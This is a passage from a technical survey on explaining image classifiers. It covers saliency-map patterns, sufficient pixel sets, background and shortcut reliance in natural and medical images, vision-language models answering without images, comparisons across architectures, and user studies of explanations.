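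Training photographs can suggest what to edit in a misclassified image. ViT-3B called a hammer standing upright outdoors a "shovel". Vasudevan and colleagues looked up the ten training images that the network represented most similarly, and all ten showed shovels standing upright outdoors. This suggests that the hammer's position or its surroundings may have led to the error. Laying the hammer down on the same ground would test the effect of its position, and moving it indoors while keeping it upright would test the effect of its surroundings.

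Cropping is easier than editing but harder to interpret. When Volkov and colleagues cropped photographs tightly around each annotated object, EVA-02's accuracy fell by 33.5 percentage points, so an error on a crop may come from the cropping itself. A correct answer is not much better evidence if the analyst tries enough crops. Guo tested ResNet-50 with 324 crops of each photograph it had misclassified. At least one crop produced the photograph's assigned label for 90% of the correctly labeled photographs and 78% of the incorrectly labeled ones.

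### Diagnosing a confuser

The moped called a "motor scooter" can serve as a worked example, with invented numbers. Suppose the photograph has 50,176 pixels, G has 20,000, S has 19,000, and they share 17,000. Then

- ground-truth coverage = 17,000 / 20,000 = 0.85
- saliency coverage = 17,000 / 19,000 ≈ 0.89
- IoU = 17,000 / 22,000 ≈ 0.77

G fills 40% of the photograph, so the chance level is 0.40, and the saliency coverage is well above it. The analyst should also check whether an edge map matches G equally well.

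The next step is to check the label. A moped in the strict sense has pedals as well as an engine. If the vehicle in the photograph has no pedals, the network may be right and the diagnosis can stop here. That might well happen with the real example, whose label is ambiguous. Suppose instead that the pedals are clearly visible.

The analyst then subtracts the map for "moped" from the map for "motor scooter". If the difference is large and positive on the smooth body panels and close to zero on the pedals, this suggests that the panels caused the error, which the analyst can test by editing the image. The scores here are the network's outputs before it converts them to probabilities.

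| Photograph | Score for "moped" | Score for "motor scooter" |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 6.0 | 6.5 |
| Different street in the background | 5.9 | 6.4 |
| Pedals painted out | 6.0 | 6.5 |
| Panels in a different colour and texture | 5.9 | 6.3 |
| Panels replaced by an open frame | 7.4 | 4.1 |

Changing the street, or the colour and texture of the panels, hardly affects the scores. Replacing the panels with an open frame reverses the prediction, so their shape drives the error. The pedals make the vehicle a moped, but painting them out changes neither score, so the network is using only part of the object.

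The coverage scores did not reveal this. The pedals may have entered S only because they shared a superpixel with a panel, so a GTC of 0.85 does not rule out a network that relies on one part of the vehicle. If painting out the pedals had lowered the "moped" score to 5.2, the diagnosis would be that the network uses the right detail but gives it too little weight. The analyst would have to repeat the test on other mopeds to find out whether the network generally doesn't use pedals or they were just too small in this photograph.

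## When a right prediction does not need the true features

In the sufficient context pattern, the prediction is right although S barely overlaps G. That does not show that the network would have been right without the object, since a saliency map may highlight only one of several sufficient sets. Suppose a photograph contains a snowmobile, a helmet and snow, each with the value 1 if visible and 0 if masked, and a network computes

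score for "snowmobile" = machine + helmet

score for "ski" = 1.5 × snow

| Visible | "Snowmobile" | "Ski" | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 2 | 1.5 | Snowmobile |
| Only the helmet | 1 | 0 | Snowmobile |
| Only the machine | 1 | 0 | Snowmobile |
| Everything except the machine | 1 | 1.5 | Ski |

A method that looks for one sufficient set could return only the helmet. Yet masking the machine changes the prediction, so the machine drives it. The helmet alone is sufficient only when the snow is masked too.

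Researchers have tested whether the true features are needed by removing the object, all but a few pixels, or the whole image.

### Removing the object

Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020), in *Noise or Signal*, sorted ImageNet photographs into nine broad classes, such as dog, bird and vehicle, and made altered copies. In one version they covered a rectangle around the object with a repeated strip of the surrounding background. In others they pasted the object onto another photograph's background. The table shows the accuracy of two ResNet-50 networks, one trained on all of ImageNet and one trained only on the nine broad classes.

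| Test images | Trained on ImageNet | Trained on nine classes |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 96.2% | 96.3% |
| Background only | 17.8% | 43.6% |
| Object on a background from the same class | 82.3% | 89.9% |
| Object on a background from a random class | 76.3% | 75.6% |

The nine-class network was right on 96.3% of the originals and 43.6% of the backgrounds, where guessing would give 11%. It must therefore have been right on both versions of at least 39.9% of the photographs. The network did not need the object in those photographs, although some of its answers were probably lucky guesses. The ImageNet network usually failed without the object, and Xiao and colleagues could not explain why it depended less on backgrounds. Training on finer classes made only a small difference, and training on more images made no noticeable difference.

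The third row controls for the cutting and pasting. The ImageNet network lost about 20 percentage points between the originals and the random backgrounds, but only 6 of those points came from the change in the background's class. For the nine-class network, that change accounted for 14.3 points.

Xiao and colleagues also report that networks trained on the original images need the background for about 35% of photographs. They counted a photograph if the network got the original right and the version with a random background wrong. This count includes errors caused by the pasting or by a new background that suggests another class, so it probably overestimates how often the network would fail if the background were missing.

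A newer test keeps ImageNet's detailed classes. In *How Far Is Too Far?*, Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026) removed the objects from 1,137 photographs, and six networks still named the missing object's class 13.3% of the time on average, compared with 0.1% for guessing among 1,000 classes. Removing only the background lowered accuracy by 12 to 16 percentage points. So the object is usually enough for a correct prediction, and for a minority of photographs the background is enough too.

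The 13.3% may be slightly inflated. Bersch and colleagues filled the holes with an inpainting program, which generates a plausible background, and had people supervise the results. Xiao and colleagues had avoided such programs because they might learn to fill a gap in a flower with an insect, which would restore the evidence the researchers were trying to remove.

### Hiding the diagnostic region

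Bissoto, Fornaciali and colleagues (2019), in *(De)Constructing Bias on Skin Lesion Datasets*, blacked out skin lesions in three steps and trained a new network on the altered images at each step. They first covered the lesion itself, which left its outline visible, then a rectangle around it, which left only its approximate size, and finally a box that took up about 70% of the image.

Even with the largest box, the networks did much better than chance. Their ROC-AUC was above the 67% that 157 dermatologists reached with the lesions visible, though the dermatologists judged a different set of images. Networks trained and tested on completely black images scored 50%, which is chance level.

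The last step did not remove all information about size. Bissoto and colleagues used a larger box where a lesion needed one, so an unusually large box still indicated a large lesion, and melanomas tend to be larger than benign lesions. As with ROAR, retraining shows only that the altered images still contain information about the diagnosis, which a network trained on complete images might not use.

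In *Mask of truth*, Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2024) trained networks on complete chest X-rays, then tested them on X-rays with the lungs hidden and on X-rays showing only the lungs. For all five conditions studied, the networks did better when the lungs were hidden. A radiology resident found only 2 of the 35 cases of disease in the X-rays with the lungs hidden.

They also trained networks on X-rays with rectangles over the lungs. The lowest ROC-AUC of these networks was 0.74, for pneumonia. A simple model that used only the patient's birth year and sex and the direction of the X-ray scored 0.60 for the same condition, so the visible part of the image must have contained information beyond those three facts.

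Some of that evidence is medically sound. The heart stays visible when only the lungs are hidden, and doctors diagnose an enlarged heart by looking at it. One of the two cases the resident found was an enlarged heart. Fluid around the lungs can also extend beyond the mask. But SHAP maps highlighted pacemakers as evidence for an enlarged heart, and in X-rays without lungs they highlighted areas at the edge of the image with no apparent connection to disease.

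### Keeping a few pixels

Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, masked 95% of the pixels in each image from CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny pictures in ten classes. They chose the 5% to keep, about 51 of 1,024 pixels, with the backward search from SIS, which masks the least important pixels first. For comparison, they also made versions that kept a random 5%.

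| Network | Full images | Selected 5% | Random 5% | Retrained on selected 5% | Retrained on random 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet20 | 92.5% | 92.5% | 10.0% | 92.5% | 50.3% |
| ResNet18 | 95.2% | 94.8% | 10.1% | 95.0% | 51.3% |
| VGG16 | 93.7% | 93.3% | 10.0% | 92.6% | 53.7% |

The networks in the first three columns of results were trained on full images, and they were about as accurate on the selected pixels as on the full images. Four people who tried to classify 100 images from the selected 5% of pixels got 19.2% right, compared with about 94% for people who see the full images.

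Carter and colleagues call this *overinterpretation*, meaning that a classifier finds strong evidence for a class in parts of an image that contain nothing a person would recognise as relevant. It differs from overfitting, which is easy to detect because an overfitted network does badly on new images. These networks kept their accuracy on test images.

The retraining results need more careful interpretation, because the choice of pixels can reveal the label. If a rule kept the top left corner of every cat picture and the bottom right corner of every dog picture, a new network could tell cats from dogs by the position of the visible patch alone. As a safeguard, Carter and colleagues selected pixels that supported the first network's predicted class, without using the true label. If the first network mistook a cat for a dog, the search kept pixels that supported "dog".

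This keeps out the true label, but the selected pixels may still encode the first network's prediction, which is right more than 92% of the time. A new network could do nearly as well by learning to decode that prediction. Consistent with this, a second ResNet18, trained on full images, classified only 25.8% of the first one's subsets correctly. Carter and colleagues argue that the subsets contain general signals, because networks of other architectures can learn from them, but those networks could also be decoding the first network's predictions.

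The random subsets are better evidence because a random choice of pixels cannot depend on the label. Networks trained on them were right about half the time, five times the chance level. So a few scattered pixels contain substantial information about the class, though much less than one would infer from the 92% to 95%.

The selected pixels are sufficient for the prediction, but the network may use quite different ones when it has the full image. The search selects for confidence on masked images, and all three networks were, on average, slightly more confident on the selected 5% than on the full image.

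On ImageNet, Carter and colleagues used the faster, gradient-guided version of SIS and found that about 9% of an image was enough, on average, for Inception v3 to stay at least 90% confident. These pixels clustered along the borders of the photographs. For a pizza they lay mostly on the plate and the table, and for a giant panda they included bamboo. The clustering depends partly on the method, because the faster search also favoured the borders on CIFAR-10, where it found different sufficient sets from the original search. The border pixels are one sufficient set, and there may be another on the pizza itself.

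### Removing the whole image

Vision-language models receive a picture and a written question and answer in words. Because the question also provides evidence, researchers can remove the picture and check whether the answer is still right. If it is, the model did not need any part of the picture, including the true features.

In *Seeing without Looking*, Lan, Walter and colleagues (2026) tested models on POPE, a benchmark of yes-or-no questions about whether an object appears in a photograph. Dropping a random 75% of the image tokens lowered the accuracy of two models by only about 3 percentage points. These models still rely on the picture, since all seven models in the study fell to near chance without any image. The models mix information between tokens before the point where Lan and colleagues dropped them, so the remaining quarter can still contain information about much of the scene.

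Masking only the object a question asks about is a closer test of whether a model needs that object's features. Lan and colleagues took questions whose right answer was "yes" and blacked out the object's pixels. The models answered "yes" to 93–99% of these questions before the masking and 67–94% after it. Blacking out the whole rectangle around the object, which also hides its silhouette, lowered the range to 44–84%. When they replaced the object with something unrelated, so that the right answer became "no", six models still answered "yes" 27–63% of the time.

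On other benchmarks, images seem to add surprisingly little to accuracy. *Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan et al., 2026) tested four commercial models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5, on six benchmarks. Without images, the models kept 70–80% of their accuracy on average. Asadi and colleagues also trained a small text-only model on the questions from a chest X-ray benchmark. It outscored the leading vision-language models and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average.

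These percentages include lucky guesses. A model that scores 60% on four-option questions would still score 25%, or 42% of its original accuracy, by guessing at random. But GPT-5.1 did worse when Asadi and colleagues told it the image was missing and asked it to guess, so its answers without that warning were not just random choices.

Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, compared blind answers with guessing more carefully. They gave five commercial and open models 4,751 questions without the images, and at least one model was right on 2,190 of them, or 46%. But five attempts make a lucky answer likely. If five models guess independently on a yes-or-no question, the probability that at least one is right is

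1 − (1/2)⁵ ≈ 0.969

| Question format | Number of questions | At least one model right without the image | Expected from guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 2,280 | 61.0% | 69.9% |
| Yes or no | 536 | 86.2% | 96.9% |
| Other open-ended | 1,935 | 17.5% | No chance level |

The first two rows are below the guessing level, partly because the models sometimes declined to answer or returned nothing, so they don't show that the questions give away the answers. The open-ended questions are more informative. For about 340 of them, at least one model answered correctly. How much the image helped also varied widely by subject. It raised average accuracy by 77 percentage points on scanned documents but by only 1 point on a set of medical exam questions.

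Models do much worse without images when the questions depend on them. *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (Singla, Garg and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to write new questions for 540 images. Without the images, six open-weight models answered about 1% to 9% correctly. Even on the original questions, from public benchmarks, their accuracy fell from 40–69% with the images to 5–9% without them. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) found a similar drop for a much stronger model, GPT-6-astra, which answered 53.6% of questions about images and videos correctly when it was shown them and 6.6% when it wasn't. In three attempts at each question without the images or videos, it was right every time on only 4 of 522 questions.

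A model that answers correctly without the image may or may not use the image when it has one. *Mirage Probes* (2026) notes that the output alone does not show whether a model ignored its image, and therefore compares answers with and without it. If the answer is the same, the model did not need the image but may have used it anyway, as with the two redundant features in min(1, x1 + x2). Replacing the image with one that has a different right answer can help distinguish a model that used the image from one that ignored it. A model that keeps giving the old answer, like those that still answered "yes" after Lan and colleagues replaced the object, is not using the evidence that changed.

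### Legitimate context and shortcuts

A prediction that relies on context can be reasonable. Xiao and colleagues point out that people use backgrounds too, and may need them when an object is blurred. *Privileged Lesion-Context Relational Distillation for Mask-Free Skin Lesion Classification* (2026) lists redness, surrounding pigmentation and the transition at the lesion's border as context that can support a diagnosis from a skin image. Tracks are likewise reasonable evidence for a streetcar, since streetcars run on them.

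*CAMEO* (2026) explains that clinicians measure the lesions that worry them, so photographs with rulers more often show malignant ones. But *Targeted Data Augmentation for bias mitigation* (2023) cites research in which ruler marks tended to appear with benign lesions. Both can be true of their own data, because the association depends on the habits of whoever took the photographs. A network that learned the association at one clinic may be wrong at another.

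One way to test for this is to measure performance on images where the association breaks. Suppose a classifier is right 95% of the time when the ruler matches the diagnosis and 40% of the time when it does not. If only 1% of the test images break the association, overall accuracy is about 94%, and nobody is likely to notice the problem. At a clinic where 30% of the images break it, accuracy falls to 78.5%. *CAMEO* likewise notes that such shortcuts can stay hidden in ordinary tests and then appear as differences in performance between skin tones, cameras and clinics.

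Editing the images can break an association. *Targeted Data Augmentation for bias mitigation* inserted frames or ruler marks into every test image. F1, a score that combines precision and recall, changed by amounts ranging from 12.7% for one network to 56.6% for another. *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models* (2026) tested the blue or purple ink that dermatologists use to mark lesions for biopsy. Adding the ink to generated pictures of plain skin confirmed that the models use it as a sign of malignancy. These edits do not change the disease, so a change in the prediction is clearly a fault. If the edit added redness around a lesion instead, a change might be appropriate.

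The other way is to test on data from elsewhere, but the results are harder to interpret. Sourget and colleagues did this with X-rays from another dataset. The networks trained on images without lungs scored between 0.51 and 0.63, close to chance, which fits the idea that they had learned shortcuts specific to the first dataset. However, the new X-rays were complete, unlike the ones these networks had learned from, and that difference alone could have lowered their scores. Networks trained on only the lungs also scored poorly, between 0.51 and 0.67.

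Good results on new data can mislead too. When Bissoto and colleagues trained networks on one collection of skin images and tested them on another, the networks still did better than chance with the lesions hidden. They suspect that the two collections share the same artefacts. If so, the artefacts were associated with the labels in both collections, and the test could not reveal that the networks relied on them.

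Whether context is legitimate evidence also depends on where the model will be used. Tracks are good evidence for a streetcar in ordinary street scenes, but a network that relies on them may fail in a museum where streetcars stand on a plain floor, or in a city where buses share the tracks.

A shortcut can even lie inside the true features. Doctors look for glaucoma in the optic disc, the area where the optic nerve leaves the eye. Sourget and colleagues found that networks trained and tested without the disc did little better than chance, or worse, as we would expect of sound classifiers. But when they changed the size of the masks around the disc, size affected the networks' outputs, although size alone is not a sign of glaucoma and varies between populations. Hiding the disc cannot reveal this problem, because a network that relies on the disc's size also needs the disc.

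## How the patterns vary between architectures

In *Shared Interest*, Boggust and colleagues conclude that the eight patterns recur across model architectures. Their image examples came from ResNet50 and their text examples from recurrent networks, so no two architectures processed the same input. These examples show that an analyst can find each pattern in both settings. Random maps can produce most of the same patterns, so an architecture that lacked one would be surprising.

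A more informative comparison would show whether the same photograph falls into the same pattern for two architectures, and how often each pattern occurs in each architecture. Later studies that use the same scores, such as Bang and colleagues' study of 195 ImageNet models, can't show this because they report only averages. The best evidence on differences between architectures comes from studies that compare which parts of the same photograph are sufficient for different networks, without using the patterns.

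### How ReX finds a sufficient set

Kelly and colleagues used the tool ReX, which needs only the network's outputs. In simplified form, it works as follows:

1. Divide the photograph into four parts and run the network on every combination of visible and masked parts.
2. Take the combinations that still get the original top class, divide their parts into smaller ones and test again. Give each part a score for its responsibility, meaning its causal influence on the classification.
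3. Repeat this from different random divisions, 20 times by default, to build up a map of responsibility.
4. Start from a fully masked image and restore pixels from the highest score to the lowest until the network gives the original top class.

The restored pixels are sufficient by construction but only approximately minimal, because finding an exact minimum is computationally intractable. ReX sets no minimum confidence, so the washbasin photograph could keep its label at a confidence of 0.04. ReX can return several sufficient sets for one photograph, but Kelly and colleagues compared only the highest-ranked one.

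### Fifteen networks on the same photographs

They ran ReX on 1,000 ImageNet photographs with 15 networks, three from each of five families. ResNet and Inception are older convolutional designs. ConvNeXt is a convolutional network with features borrowed from transformers. ViT is the standard vision transformer, and EVA is a version of it built to scale to a billion parameters or more. The table gives the range within each family for the 500 photographs with known labels. Set sizes are percentages of the image.

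| Family | Average set | Right predictions | Wrong predictions | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt | 5.0–8.1% | 4.8–7.5% | 6.1–12.2% | 88.0–89.4% |
| EVA | 5.4–7.0% | 5.2–6.8% | 6.5–9.0% | 89.0–89.4% |
| ViT | 9.9–15.6% | 9.8–15.4% | 11.1–17.0% | 87.2–90.0% |
| ResNet | 13.4–14.4% | 13.0–13.7% | 15.5–18.7% | 82.8–84.2% |
| Inception | 23.0–25.0% | 22.4–24.6% | 26.1–27.1% | 80.0–84.0% |

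These differences are large enough to change which pattern a prediction fits. Suppose an object fills 30% of a photograph and the ReX set S lies entirely inside it. If S is a ConvNeXt set covering 5% of the photograph, ground-truth coverage is 0.17 and a correct prediction fits the sufficient subset pattern. If S is an Inception set covering 25%, coverage is 0.83 and the same prediction is human aligned.

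The smallest sets belong to one convolutional family and one transformer family, and the ranges for ViT and ResNet overlap, so the split between transformers and convolutional networks does not explain set size. Kelly and colleagues conclude that larger models tend to have smaller sets, and suggest that this may be a sign of overfitting. But the networks also differ in input size and pretraining data, so the study can't isolate the effect of architecture.

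Kelly and colleagues acknowledge that set size also depends on how well a network handles masked photographs. A network that handles them badly will need more visible pixels to recover its prediction, even if it relies on very few pixels in the complete photograph.

How much of an image is needed to preserve a prediction may depend as much on the search method as on the network. Carter and colleagues used a gradient-guided search and needed about 9% of an image, on average, to keep Inception v3 at least 90% confident. ReX needed 24% for the same architecture, although it only had to preserve the top class. Any pixel set that yields 90% confidence also preserves the top class, so the sets from ReX are probably far from the smallest possible. The choice of images may explain some of the difference, because Carter and colleagues searched only photographs that the network classified with at least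 90% confidence.

### Right answers from different pixels

To compare locations, Kelly and colleagues took the best network from each family and the photographs that all five classified correctly. They measured the overlap of two sets A and B with the Dice coefficient,

2|A ∩ B| / (|A| + |B|)

which is 0 for sets with no common pixels and 1 for identical sets. The averages ranged from 0.14, for EVA and Inception, to 0.30, for ConvNeXt and ViT. For a single pair of sets, these values correspond to an IoU of about 0.08 and 0.18.

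The overlap is low partly because the sets differ in size. If one set covers 5.2% of the image and the other 22.4%, as for the EVA and Inception networks, the Dice coefficient cannot exceed 0.38, even when the smaller set lies wholly inside the larger. Two randomly placed sets of these sizes would score about 0.08, so 0.14 is a little above chance and well below the maximum. In some photographs, the sets do not overlap at all. For a seashell, most of the networks' sets lay around the upper part of the shell, while the set for a ResNet lay in a different region.

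Two networks can classify the same photograph correctly using different pixels because photographs contain redundant evidence. For example, in the function min(1, x1 + x2), either feature alone is enough. One network may have learned to use only x1 and another only x2, or both networks may use both features while ReX ranks x1 first for one and x2 first for the other. A low Dice coefficient could result from either case.

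Kelly and Chockler extended ReX to find *complete* sets, which are sufficient and whose removal also changes the label. They tested three networks and found that the patterns of sufficiency and necessity differ between them. Removing a complete set from the ladybug photograph changed ResNet50's answer to "leaf beetle". In the washbasin photograph, a set that also reproduced the original confidence covered 82% of the image. *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026) applies sufficient and complete sets to medical images, and reports that complete sets are generally larger. Photographs can have several sufficient sets, but ReX found no more than one in any of the paper's medical images.

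### Whether one network's pixels work for another

A more direct test is to give one network's sufficient pixels to another network. Carter and colleagues did this on CIFAR-10 with the 5% of each image's pixels that they had selected for one ResNet18. A ResNet20 classified 29.2% of the masked images correctly, a VGG16 27.5%, and a second ResNet18 25.8%. The failure to transfer therefore has little to do with architecture, since the second ResNet18 did slightly worse than the other two networks.

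New networks trained on the selected pixels do much better, even when a different architecture selected them:

| Pixels selected by | New network | New network's accuracy on those pixels | Same architecture's usual accuracy on full images |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet20 | ResNet18 | 92.5% | 95.2% |
| ResNet20 | VGG16 | 92.5% | 93.7% |
| ResNet18 | ResNet20 | 94.9% | 92.5% |
| ResNet18 | VGG16 | 94.9% | 93.7% |
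| VGG16 | ResNet20 | 92.1% | 92.5% |
| VGG16 | ResNet18 | 92.6% | 95.2% |

The new networks appear to be decoding the first network's prediction from its choice of pixels. A ResNet20 trained on pixels selected by a ResNet18 is over 2 percentage points more accurate than one trained on full images, although it receives only 5% of each image. A ResNet18 trained on a ResNet20's pixels loses almost 3 points. In both cases the new network's accuracy is close to that of the network that selected the pixels, which was 94.8% for the ResNet18 and 92.5% for the ResNet20.

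A ResNet20 trained on these selected pixels also did poorly on full images, classifying 21% correctly, compared with 39% for one trained on random pixels. This fits the same explanation but doesn't prove it, because neither network was trained on full images.

### Are the sets larger or smaller when a network is wrong?

Kelly and colleagues found larger sets for wrong predictions. They estimated the increase at 2.6%, with a standard error of 0.4%, using a statistical model. These figures are percentage points of image area, since the differences for individual networks average about 2.5 points. The sets for wrong predictions are about 20% larger than those for right predictions. The increase appears in all 15 networks, though each made only about 50 to 100 errors.

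Carter and colleagues found the opposite on CIFAR-10. Their sets were smaller for wrong predictions, for all three architectures and at every confidence threshold they tried. The same held on CIFAR-10-C, a version of the dataset with corruptions such as noise and blur. They could rule out lower confidence as the explanation, because the networks were less confident in their errors, which should make a given threshold harder to reach and so require larger sets.

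| | Carter and colleagues | Kelly and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Images | Tiny pictures, 10 classes | Photographs, 1,000 classes |
| Networks | Three convolutional networks | 15 large networks, some of them transformers |
| When a set is sufficient | Confidence reaches a threshold, such as 99% | The original class comes first, at any confidence |
| Predictions included | Only those at or above the threshold | All |
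| Search | Mask single pixels, starting from the full image | Test large parts, then restore pixels by score |
| Masking value | Average colour, which is 0 after preprocessing | 0 after preprocessing |
| Sets for errors | Smaller | Larger |

The masking values are similar, so they probably don't explain the conflict, but the definition of sufficiency might. Suppose a network ranks the correct class first once 3% of a photograph is visible, but needs 10% to reach 99% confidence. In another photograph, it ranks a wrong class first only at 6%, because the right class scores almost as high, and reaches 99% confidence in the wrong class at 8%. The error has the larger sufficient set by the criterion of Kelly and colleagues and the smaller one by that of Carter and colleagues.

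The choice of predictions could have a similar effect. A 99% threshold keeps only the errors the network made with very high confidence, while Kelly and colleagues also included errors made with lower confidence. Testing both explanations would require applying both criteria to the same networks and images, which neither paper does.

Two other explanations remain untested. Set size varies a lot by class. For Inception v3, Carter and colleagues found averages from 1.1% of the image for "bearskin" to 40.0% for "English foxhound". If a network makes most of its errors on dog breeds, and dog breeds need large sets, errors will have larger sets even if being wrong does not itself affect set size. Wrong labels could also hide part of the real difference, as Kelly and colleagues note, because many apparent errors on ImageNet are correct answers to mislabelled photographs.

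### Transformers and convolutional networks

In *Comparing the Decision-Making Mechanisms by Transformers and CNNs via Explanation Methods*, Jiang, Khorram and Li (2022) looked for several sufficient sets in each photograph. They divided 5,000 ImageNet photographs into 49 patches each and searched for the smallest combinations of patches that kept at least 90% of the network's original confidence when the rest of the photograph was blurred. They then removed patches from each combination one at a time and counted the smaller combinations that still kept at least half the original confidence. The table shows averages per photograph for seven of their 13 networks.

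| Network | Type | Sufficient sets found | Patches per set | Smaller combinations that keep half the confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | Convolutional | 6.9 | 7.2 | 330 |
| ResNet50 | Convolutional | 6.8 | 7.3 | 297 |
| ResNet50-C2 | Convolutional, newer training | 11.0 | 5.9 | 569 |
| ConvNeXt-T | Convolutional, newer design | 10.3 | 6.1 | 5,360 |
| Swin-T | Transformer | 8.9 | 8.0 | 7,268 |
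| DeiT-S | Transformer | 9.0 | 7.7 | 2,408 |
| DeiT-S, distilled | Transformer trained to imitate a convolutional network | 10.2 | 5.8 | 468 |

Every network had several sufficient sets per photograph, although these can share patches.

The last column distinguishes two ways of combining evidence. Jiang and colleagues call a network *compositional* if it adds up evidence from many parts, so losing one lowers its confidence only slightly. They call it *disjunctive* if it needs only a few parts but can use any of several combinations, like a logical OR. Swin-T and ConvNeXt-T are strongly compositional, while the older convolutional networks and the distilled transformer are more disjunctive.

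To their surprise, the main cause was normalisation, the step that rescales values inside the network, rather than attention or convolution. Batch normalisation rescales each channel separately, while layer normalisation rescales across channels. When they replaced layer normalisation with batch normalisation in variants of ConvNeXt and Swin, the last count fell by 78% in both, from 3,090 to 673 in ConvNeXt and from 4,276 to 943 in Swin. They suggest that a few very strong channels dominate the output under batch normalisation.

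The differences in set size are less reliable, because the ranking of the networks changed with the masking value. With a blurred background, Swin-T needed more patches than ResNet50, 8.0 against 7.3. With a plain grey background it needed fewer, 7.0 against 7.7. Swin-T still had many more of the smaller combinations, 1,374 against 234, so the finding about how the networks combine evidence held when the masking value changed.

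Kelly and colleagues also object to the 90% rule because a set can meet it without the original class scoring highest. If the network's confidence was 0.3, a set that gives 0.27 counts as sufficient even if another class scores 0.4.

Jiang and colleagues also revealed the regions that mattered most to one network and measured another network's confidence as more of the image appeared. Scores are relative to the second network's confidence on the full photograph. ConvNeXt-T scored 0.82 with regions chosen for VGG19, but VGG19 scored 0.65 with regions chosen for ConvNeXt-T. The researchers conclude that older networks use fewer features and that newer networks also use most of those features.

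This transfer is much better than Carter and colleagues found, but the tests differ. Jiang and colleagues revealed regions, which can contain a recognisable part of the object, over a blurred copy of the photograph. Their scores also average over stages at which most of the image is visible. Scattered single pixels are more likely to work only for the network used to select them.

### Text models

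In *To what extent do human explanations of model behavior align*, Prasad, Nie and colleagues (2020) compared eight text models on judging whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. People had written sentences that fooled a model, then explained why the correct label was right and why they thought the model had failed. For 60 examples that all eight models got wrong, three of the researchers marked the words that each explanation treated as important. The agreement score is the correlation between these marks and integrated gradients, minus the correlation obtained with an explanation of another example.

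| Model | Type | Agreement | Accuracy on the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, base | Transformer | 0.39 | 48.0% |
| ELECTRA, base | Transformer | 0.33 | 52.3% |
| RoBERTa, base | Transformer | 0.31 | 50.5% |
| BInferSent | Recurrent | 0.29 | 40.0% |
| BERT, large | Transformer | 0.27 | 49.2% |
| RoBERTa, large | Transformer | 0.21 | 55.4% |
| ELECTRA, large | Transformer | 0.20 | 58.1% |
| Bag of words | Ignores word order | 0.04 | 35.8% |

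The recurrent model agreed with people more than any of the large transformers did, although it was much less accurate. Across training runs, the correlation between agreement and accuracy was 0.42, but it fell to −0.04 without the bag-of-words model, which scored low on both.

Because every example is an error, high agreement here is closer to the confuser pattern than to the human-aligned one. The match is inexact because the maps explain the correct label instead of the predicted one and ignore the signs of the attributions. Prasad and colleagues could not check agreement on right predictions because people had written explanations only when a model failed.

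The lower agreement of larger models may also come from the saliency method. *Machine Reading, Fast and Slow* (2022) tested models of different sizes on questions about a text, and compared saliency scores with the words a reader should need to answer them. Larger models agreed less with these words under integrated gradients, but tended to agree significantly more under occlusion.

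## What analysts can do with the patterns

An analyst usually has one network and wants to know whether to trust it or what to fix. Boggust and colleagues tried their patterns on such questions in three case studies. Other researchers have run larger experiments to test whether saliency maps help people and whether training a network to match the annotations improves it.

### Three case studies

A dermatologist spent 30 minutes reviewing the predictions of a network that classifies skin lesions as malignant or benign, going through them pattern by pattern with LIME maps. Boggust and colleagues had trained the network to a balanced accuracy of 82%. The human-aligned predictions made a good impression, but in the sufficient context and distractor patterns, S often covered skin at the edge of the picture or artefacts that occur only in the dataset's benign photographs. The dermatologist could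 accept a few such cases, but said "I would discard the model" after seeing how many there were.

That may well be the right decision, but Boggust and colleagues do not report masking the artefacts to check whether the predictions changed. A tool that gathers all the low-overlap predictions on one screen could also make a sound classifier look bad. They could have tested for this by using the same tool to show the dermatologist a second network, trained without the artefacts.

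The next participant, who had helped develop the SIS method, spent 45 minutes with beer reviews annotated for appearance. In the original analysis, this researcher had skimmed a long, unsorted file. With the reviews sorted, the researcher quickly saw that the single word "beautiful" was enough for some correct predictions, although general praise should not be enough to judge appearance. The same reliance led to errors in other reviews. The researcher also noticed faulty annotations for the first time.

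The finding about "beautiful" is better supported than the one about skin artefacts. SIS finds its sets by masking, so the network was tested with only that word visible and gave nearly the same score. Most SIS sets lay inside the annotations, which also reassured the researcher, but this is weaker evidence for the method because saliency coverage also depends on the network.

In the last case study, Boggust and colleagues demonstrated their probing tool themselves, marking regions of the otterhound photograph to see which three classes had the best-matching maps. Marking only the dog's snout still produced three dog breeds. Marking a stone wall produced "cliff", "cliff dwelling" and "promontory", and a hand produced "cleaver", "notebook" and "space bar". The network may associate hands with things people hold or touch. But every region has three best-matching classes, so these results don't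 show that the network needs a hand to recognise a cleaver. Masking the hands in photographs of cleavers would test that.

One participant is enough to show that something can happen, such as a doctor finding a reason to reject a classifier within half an hour, but is weak evidence of how often it would happen. If only one dermatologist in ten would have reacted this way, there was still a 10% chance of picking one who would. Neither study had a comparison group, so we also can't tell how much of the benefit came from the sorting. The SIS author was looking at familiar data for a second time, which could lead to new discoveries even without the sorting.

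*Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) sorts differently, by dividing images into meaningful segments and tabulating the average saliency of each. In its tests, this exposed shortcuts present in only a small fraction of the images. An analyst can identify the helmet from such a table, whereas a low coverage score shows only that S lies outside G.

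### Do saliency maps help people understand a model?

*How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance* (Müller, 2024) reviewed 68 user studies of saliency maps for images, 47 of which compared people who had maps with people who did not. Maps helped in 26 of the 47, made no difference in 33 and did harm in 14. These counts overlap because one study can report several results, and they don't reflect the size of the effects. Maps helped most consistently with detecting biased models.

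*What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) reports one of the larger experiments, with 1,150 people recruited online. Three times, participants studied five images along with a network's predictions, then guessed its predictions for seven new images. Some saw saliency maps while studying, but nobody saw maps during the tests. A control group saw maps of eye-catching areas, made without using the network.

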